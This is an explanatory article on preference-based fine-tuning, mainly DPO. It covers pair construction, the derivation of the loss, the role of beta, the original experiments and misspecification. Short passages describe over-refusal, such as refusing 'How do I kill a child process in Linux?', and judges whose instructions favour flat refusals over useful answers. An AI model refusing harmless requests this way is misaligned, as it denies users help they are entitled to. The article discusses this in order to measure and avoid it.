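# Preference-based fine-tuning on chosen and rejected responses: what it optimises and how it fails

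## What is a preference pair, and what is done with it?

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers give a language model a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and one marked rejected, and adjust the model's parameters so that it favours the chosen one over the rejected one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use preference-based fine-tuning to make chat models more helpful, improve their reasoning and teach them which requests to refuse. The training can also cause a model to overfit the pairs, become less likely to produce the chosen responses, or start refusing harmless questions.

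### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

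$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. $\pi$ stands for "policy", a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

Such products get very small. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of one half, the response would have a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Even an excellent answer has a tiny probability, because it is one of a vast number of possible wordings. Developers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, here $200 \times \ln 0.5$, or about −139. Logarithms also make comparison easy, because the difference between two log-probabilities is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities.

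Every extra token adds a negative number (or at best zero) to the sum, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. Some recipes divide by length to correct for this. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of models for Japanese and English, reports using the plain sum in DPO training.

### From text predictor to assistant

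Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, explains that such a model continues the user's text instead of answering it. Given a question, a base model may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

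Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them, which means raising the log-probability of each given response. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the data. Each example contains one response, and the only lesson is "more of this". Preference training adds a response to move away from. It also changes what developers have to collect: as Rafailov and colleagues point out, people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program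 checks the outcome, for instance by running tests on the model's code.

### What is in a pair

Preference data consist of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response ($w$ for winning) and $y_l$ is the rejected response ($l$ for losing). Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg if I want a firm yolk?" The chosen response might be "About ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." The rejected one might be three paragraphs on egg cookery that give the time only at the end.

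A safety pair has the same form. For example, if a user asks how to read a former partner's email without her finding out, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response gives working instructions.

In the original method, people decide which response in a pair is better, and they still do for some datasets. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 human-labelled pairs, and in 91% of them an expert wrote the chosen response. But Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that most modern DPO relies on a strong model for the labels. For LLM-jp-4, the judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored most responses from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and responses to safety prompts from 1 to 5 for safety.

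The judge's instructions, which are easy to overlook, determine which response counts as better. The thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) tells its judge to pick the more harmless response and to consider helpfulness only when the two are equally harmless. Under that instruction, the judge can prefer a flat refusal to a useful answer that carries a slight risk.

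Rules can also decide which response loses. Mistral automatically marks any response that gets stuck in an endless loop as the loser when training its small Ministral 3 models, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). Other developers start from labels on single responses. In the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each response is labelled safe or unsafe, and *Suan* (2026) describes how to turn those labels into pairs.

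Some pairs are labelled by which model wrote each response, without anyone comparing the two. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this for the family's reasoning models. They took every chosen response from a model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the bigger model writes the better answer. A dataset can also mix methods. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3 also has a DPO set with 125,000 pairs ordered by model size, 125,000 ordered by a GPT judge, and 10,000 from longer conversations.

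### Where the responses come from

On-policy pairs contain responses sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy pairs contain responses from other sources, such as other models or human writers. Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model, usually saved after SFT, that they use to measure how much training changes it. They acknowledge that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets.

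LLM-jp-4 is a clear example of on-policy data. Its developers sampled four responses per prompt from their own SFT model and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They dropped pairs whose scores were too close or whose lengths differed by a factor of more than 1.5. That left 154,561 pairs for the smaller of their two models. The expert-written answers and the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs are off-policy.

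The distinction between on-policy and off-policy data is blurry, because training changes the model while the dataset stays fixed. Pairs that are on-policy at the start become slightly outdated as training proceeds. For this reason some papers, including *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, class all DPO on a fixed dataset as off-policy. Online DPO avoids the problem by generating new pairs during training. For each training example, Mistral sampled two responses from the current policy and ranked them with a reward model.

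### A pair records an order and nothing else

LLM-jp-4's developers use the judge's scores only to select pairs. A prompt whose best and worst samples scored 10 and 2 yields the same kind of record as one whose best and worst samples scored 7 and 5.

The two responses in a pair can be very similar. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model from Thomson Reuters, includes two summaries of a legal document, with factuality scores of 0.94 and 0.71. Both correctly point out that the document covers English courts when the question was about Scottish ones. The rejected summary adds a condition and a case citation that the document does not contain. The rejected response in a triple can therefore be a decent summary with two errors, or it can be instructions for breaking into someone's email.

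A chosen response can still be bad. The thesis's judge has to pick a winner even when both answers are harmful, so the chosen response may only be the less harmful of the two. Even a competent chosen response may be a poor example to imitate. When Ettinger and colleagues ran further SFT on the chosen responses alone, the average benchmark score of a 7-billion-parameter development model fell from 70.3 to 64.5, although the same responses were useful when paired with rejected ones.

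A preference pair records only which response ranks higher, so developers have to add any other information they want it to convey. A variant called SafeDPO adds two flags to each pair, recording whether each response is safe. Mistral replaces the hard labels with probabilities, which can show that two responses are nearly tied.

### From orders to rewards

To learn from orders, one needs an account of how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

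$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 98% for a difference of 4.

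So in this model, the more consistently labellers prefer one response, the larger its lead. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer it, its lead is about 1. With only one label per pair, consistency can't be measured, so the size of the lead has to be inferred from how similar responses fare in other pairs. The model also assumes that people rank all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent labellers who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

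The Bradley–Terry model calculates a preference probability only from the difference between two responses' rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, equivalent functions give the same preference probabilities, so no number of pairs can distinguish them. The data therefore cannot show whether the responses to a prompt are all excellent or all terrible.

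RLHF puts this model to work in two steps. Developers begin by fitting a reward model $r_\phi$, often the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

which is small when the chosen responses get clearly higher scores than the rejected ones. After that they train the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximise

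$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it grows as the policy shifts towards responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ weights the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23, subtracted from its reward.

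The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. A policy that drifts far enough can get high scores for responses that no labeller would like. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This requires keeping several models in memory and sampling new responses throughout training. DPO still uses the preference pairs, the Bradley–Terry model and the reference model, but it trains the policy directly on the pairs with a logistic loss and no separate reward model.

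### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one. For example, a programmer who asks "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" wants to stop a program, and a model over-refuses if it replies that it cannot help with violence.

Measuring refusal takes two numbers. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, and the harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that it refuses. The harmful refusal rate means little without the benign one, because a model that refuses everything also refuses 100% of harmful prompts.

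Preference pairs can train a model to refuse a request or to answer it. In the email example, the chosen response is a refusal. A pair for the Linux question would have the command as the chosen response and the refusal as the rejected one.

### Where developers train on pairs now

Lambert recalls that many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF when the DPO paper came out in May 2023. They took until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work. In model reports from 2025 and 2026, DPO is usually one of several training stages, with reinforcement learning before or after it.

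DPO most often comes before reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's reasoning models went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, and 74.1 after all three. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the gap of less than a point between DPO and reinforcement learning is weak evidence of a difference. Chen and colleagues ran two DPO stages on Thomson to prepare it for reinforcement learning, which takes more computation. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), Nvidia combined DPO with a loss on single responses in the first of five stages for the model of that name, and used reinforcement learning in the other four.

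Mistral reversed the order for its Ministral 3 reasoning models, using online DPO last to polish their conversation. Its ordinary chat models got only SFT and online DPO. LLM-jp-4 likewise had SFT, then DPO, with no further training before evaluation. Phoenix-VL 1.5, a model that handles images as well as text, was also trained with online DPO, to avoid the mismatch between a fixed dataset and a changing model. After that stage, 3.8% of outputs still ran on without end, a lower rate than at earlier checkpoints, according to the *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026).

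Other recipes rely on RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes how Nvidia made it the last reinforcement learning stage for another model in the same family. For the newer Nemotron 3.5 models, Nvidia used mainly RLHF to train an "alignment teacher", a specialist model for chat. Even without DPO, this training still centred on comparing two responses, one from the teacher and a fixed one from Google's open model Gemma 4, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

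Lambert, an Olmo 3 co-author, thinks DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers to use a method that could produce a better one. He calls these views hypotheses. None of the reports above comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini team, so they don't show how much the largest developers still train on pairs in this way.

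## What does the DPO loss optimise?

The DPO loss is the loss used to train the reward model in RLHF, but with the reward model's score replaced by a quantity calculated from the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues justify this substitution by deriving a formula for the policy that RLHF would ideally produce for a given reward, then solving it for the reward.

### The best policy for a given reward

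RLHF maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty. Since the KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, the objective for a prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$ is a single average. In this derivation, $\pi(y)$ is short for $\pi(y \mid x)$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Moving the reward inside the logarithm then gives

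$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability for a response, times a factor that grows with the reward. If these products summed to 1 over all responses, the whole expression would be a KL divergence. They generally don't, so the next step is to divide them by their sum, known as the partition function:

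$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This sum depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on the policy. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is the one that minimises the KL divergence. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by reward.

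Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products sum to 2.79. The best policy then has probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, so the least likely response becomes the most likely. With $\beta = 1$, the same rewards change the probabilities only slightly, to 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23.

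Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible responses of just 20 tokens. So the formula describes the best policy without giving a practical way to build it.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

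$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-response example, the last response has a first term of $0.1 \times \ln(0.53/0.2)$, or about 0.097, and a second term of $0.1 \times \ln 2.79$, or about 0.103. They sum to its reward of 0.2.

The second term still contains the sum that nobody can calculate, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, so the term cancels:

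$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

This equation links the preference labels directly to the best policy. The last step is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and look for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. That means minimising

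$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The implicit reward of a response is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. It is positive if the response is more likely under the trained model than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$.

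DPO therefore still fits a reward model to the pairs. Lambert writes in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often miss this because DPO seems to train a policy directly. DPO does both at once because the policy's log-ratios are the reward.

For each pair, the loss uses the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model. The model generates no text during training. Since the reference model never changes, developers can calculate its log-probabilities in advance, which by Lambert's estimate cuts peak memory use by about half.

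The DPO loss has no separate KL term. As Liu and colleagues note, the KL constraint enters only through the reference model. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates, whereas the DPO loss covers only the two responses in each pair.

### Why dropping the prompt's term is harmless

As the previous section explained, equivalent rewards, which differ by an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, give the same preference probabilities. They also have the same best policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. If all three rewards in the example went up by 5, the best policy's probabilities would still be 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. RLHF can therefore use any of a set of equivalent rewards.

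Implicit rewards can represent the same preferences as unrestricted rewards, even though a policy's probabilities must sum to 1, which limits the values its log-ratios can take. Theorem 1 in Rafailov and colleagues' paper shows that, given $\beta > 0$ and a reference model that assigns every response a probability above zero, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$.

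To prove this, we take any reward, find its best policy, and subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the reward. The result has the required form, and it is equivalent to the original reward because the subtracted amount depends only on the prompt. In the example, subtracting 0.103 from each reward leaves −0.103, −0.003 and 0.097.

A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one such reward, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. Fitting an implicit reward is therefore as general as fitting an ordinary reward model. The theorem shows what some policy could represent, but it doesn't guarantee that training on a limited set of pairs will find that policy, and in practice the equivalence with RLHF can break down.

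Many later methods keep this structure. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) compared 33 preference objectives by reducing each to a standard form where possible. Ten, including DPO, turned out to be the same, although some had been derived from game theory. Gaikwad counts two objectives as the same if they lead to the same ordering of responses and the same optimal decisions, so they can still behave differently during training.

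### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient, which removes the leading minus sign. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is then a push that makes the chosen response more likely. The term with $y_l$ has the opposite sign and makes the rejected response less likely. (The paper's appendix swaps the two responses inside $\sigma$ by mistake. The version in its main text, given here, is correct.)

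The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales both pushes. At the start, the policy is the same as the reference model, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a weight of 0.5. At a margin of −2, where the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, the weight is 0.88. At a margin of 2 it is 0.12, and at 4 it is 0.02. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the model still gets wrong and largely leaves alone those it has already learned. The weight never reaches zero, so every pair still contributes some gradient towards a larger margin.

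Without the weight, the two pushes would never weaken. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with a baseline called unlikelihood, which raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. The model degenerated and, when asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, wrote "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective can always improve by making the rejected response less likely. They print only two such samples, but say the outputs were generally meaningless for summarisation and dialogue, and they left the baseline out of those comparisons.

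Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget some of its training data, provides stronger evidence for this explanation. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of unwanted text with no weighting. Models trained this way quickly drifted far from their starting point and produced gibberish. The researchers then removed the chosen response from the DPO loss. The remaining loss only lowers the probability of the rejected response, with a weight that shrinks once that response has become unlikely.

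They proved that, in a simplified setting, this version moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, it gave reasonable results when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. These experiments used no chosen responses, so they show that a fading weight is useful even without a push towards better text. The fading weight slows collapse but doesn't rule it out.

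### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Before training, both implicit rewards are 0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. After training, the log-probabilities are −42 for the chosen response and −50 for the rejected one.

- The chosen response's implicit reward is $0.1 \times (-42 + 40) = -0.2$.
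- The rejected response's implicit reward is $0.1 \times (-50 + 38) = -1.2$.
- The margin is $-0.2 - (-1.2) = 1.0$.
- The loss is $-\log \sigma(1.0) = 0.313$.
- The gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-1.0) = 0.269$.

This training went well as measured by the loss. The rejected response was about seven times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, and the chosen one is now about 3,000 times as likely as the rejected one under the policy. But the chosen response's log-probability has dropped by 2, so the model is about seven times less likely to produce it than before ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). The rejected response has become about 160,000 times less likely.

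The loss depends only on the difference. Very different results can have exactly the same margin, loss and gradient weight:

| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both fall | −42 | −50 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −35 | −43 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
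| Only chosen rises | −30 | −38 | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), which applies DPO to speech models, also notes that the margin can grow when the chosen response becomes more likely, when the rejected one becomes less likely, or when both become less likely but the rejected one drops more.

The policy can make both responses in a pair less likely, because they are only two of a vast number of responses and others can take up the lost probability. The loss for that pair doesn't determine which ones. This is consistent with the result that each class of equivalent rewards has only one member that a policy can represent. That result rules out lowering the log-probability of every response by the same amount, since the probabilities would no longer sum to 1.

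In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of such a shared shift. They trained models on lists of responses ranked from best to worst. Like standard DPO's, their loss depends only on differences between scores, but each score is an average log-probability per token, with no reference model. In one run, the model scored the best response highest in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, yet almost every text it wrote degenerated into repeating a single meaningless token.

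The researchers traced the collapse to a change in the model's internal activations that was nearly the same for chosen and rejected responses. In the four collapsed runs where they measured its effect, this change lowered the scores of both responses by 15 to 65 per token but moved the margin between them by less than 3. Standard DPO runs also had a shared shift, but their text remained intact. The experiments therefore show that a difference-based loss can miss a large drop in both scores, but not that ordinary DPO ends in this kind of collapse. A later section covers why the chosen response loses probability in DPO itself.

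### What β does

In the RLHF objective, a high $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a low $\beta$ lets it move further from it to gain reward. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ has the same effect. If 73% of labellers prefer a response, fitting that preference requires a margin of 1. The log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 10 to reach this margin when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 2 when $\beta = 0.5$. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a smaller $\beta$ requires lowering the rejected response's probability further to fit a given preference probability.

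*SP^2DPO* (2026), which sets a different $\beta$ for each pair, describes $\beta$ in the opposite way, with larger values producing stronger updates and smaller ones keeping the policy closer to the reference model.

*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) explains how both descriptions can be right. $\beta$ affects how much the model must change to reach a given loss, but it also multiplies the gradient, so it affects how fast the model changes. At the start of training, when every pair's weight is 0.5, halving $\beta$ halves the gradient. If $\beta$ is very small and the learning rate is unchanged, the model needs a huge change to reach a given loss but barely moves towards it.

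Kruzhilov tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent and several values of $\beta$. At the smallest value, 0.0005, the policy stayed close to the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 per token at 0.002, but was only 0.54 at 0.01. So as $\beta$ increased, the policy first ended up further from the reference model, then closer again. The description in *SP^2DPO* fits the smaller values of $\beta$, and the textbook description fits the larger ones.

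The turning point depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter updates. Adaptive optimisers, which rescale each update, mask much of the effect unless $\beta$ is very small. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, far above the values where Kruzhilov saw the reversal. The textbook description is probably more accurate for settings like theirs, although Kruzhilov's experiments cover only models of up to 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights.

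Loss values from runs with different $\beta$ are not comparable. The loss depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the change in log-ratios, so a large $\beta$ with a small change can give the same loss as a small $\beta$ with a large change. Kruzhilov trained two models with almost identical validation losses, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, differed by about 14 percentage points.

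To separate the two effects, Kruzhilov divides the loss by $\beta$, which leaves the best solution unchanged. This also allows $\beta$ to be zero, which makes the loss linear in the difference between log-ratios and fixes the gradient weight at one half. Up to a constant, this is the unweighted objective again, and these runs were less stable than any with a positive $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in unlearning, where their method becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy has to move before a pair's gradient weight fades.

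### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They compared it mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

The sentiment task was the most controlled. A GPT-2-large model was trained to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. For each of 25,000 openings, the researchers sampled four continuations and made six pairs, which the classifier labelled. They compared 22 training runs by each policy's reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward, although both methods have the same objective. This is good evidence that DPO can optimise that objective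 efficiently on a task with very short prompts and a reward that a classifier can compute.

The summarisation experiment started from a version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, that had been fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts, and it used existing human preferences. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO was less affected. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26% at temperature zero.

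The four-point lead on Reddit posts is smaller than the effect of changing the judge's instructions. In a direct comparison between DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time when asked only which was better, and 54% when also asked to value conciseness. Human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time, though two people comparing the same summaries agreed only 65% of the time. The main results use the second prompt because it matched human judgements more closely.

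The dialogue task used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 170,000 conversations, and Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. No SFT model was available, so the researchers made one by fine-tuning Pythia on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the dataset's chosen responses when GPT-4 judged them. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for normal use.

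This task had no working RLHF model to compare with. The researchers tried a public model trained with PPO but couldn't get it to outperform the untuned Pythia, so they treated the best of 128 samples as a rough substitute.

These results were strong evidence that DPO could replace a more complicated method at small scale, especially as the researchers had hardly tuned $\beta$, but they didn't settle which method is better. Lambert's textbook cites several later comparisons, some using the same data for both methods, in which reinforcement learning did slightly better. Lambert adds that the data and starting model usually matter more than the algorithm.

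## When does DPO reach the same result as RLHF?

With unlimited data and perfect training, DPO reaches the same policy as RLHF if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the language model can represent the best policy $\pi^*$, and the preference pairs cover the relevant responses.

Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $m$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. Over many labels, the average DPO loss on this comparison is

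$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-m)$$

The expected loss on a pair of responses is smallest when $\sigma(m) = p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in implicit reward, $m$, then equals the true difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through other responses, they determine every difference in implicit reward. Only the policy $\pi^*$ has those differences.

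The second term comes from labellers who disagree with the majority, and it stops $m$ from growing without limit. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so this term is missing and $m$ can keep growing. The next section covers the consequences.

The earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, shows why coverage matters. If the data compare only the first two responses, the DPO loss determines only the ratio between their probabilities, so the third response could have a probability of 0.01 or 0.99 at the same loss. RLHF has no data on the third response either, but moving 99% of the probability there would incur a KL penalty of about 0.15 in units of reward.

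### When the model cannot represent the reward

The theorem that every reward function has a matching policy considers all possible probability distributions over responses. A real model has a limited number of parameters and can't produce all of them. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove that DPO then finds the closest fit the model can represent, weighting each comparison by how often it appears in the data.

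Their smallest example has three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta = \frac{1}{Z}\left(e^{\theta},\; e^{-\theta},\; 1\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. At $\theta = 0$ all three responses are equally likely, and this is the reference model. Raising $\theta$ makes $y_1$ more likely and $y_2$ less likely, so a good training method should lower it.

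Now suppose that almost all the pairs compare $y_1$ with $y_3$. Labellers correctly prefer $y_1$, whose reward is higher by 1. The implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_3$ is $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta = 1/\beta$. But this also makes $y_2$, the best response, the least likely of the three. With $\beta = 1$, the results are:

| Training | θ | y₁ (reward 2) | y₂ (reward 3) | y₃ (reward 1) | Average reward |
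|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly y₁ against y₃ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly y₁ against y₂ | −0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | about −1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of $y_1$ with $y_3$ are more than about 3.65 times as common as each of the others. This happens even with unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, exact optimisation and a reference model that gives every response a reasonable probability, so more data of the same kind would not help. RLHF has the same one-parameter policy, but it uses the reward of every response that the policy generates, so it takes the higher reward of $y_2$ into account.

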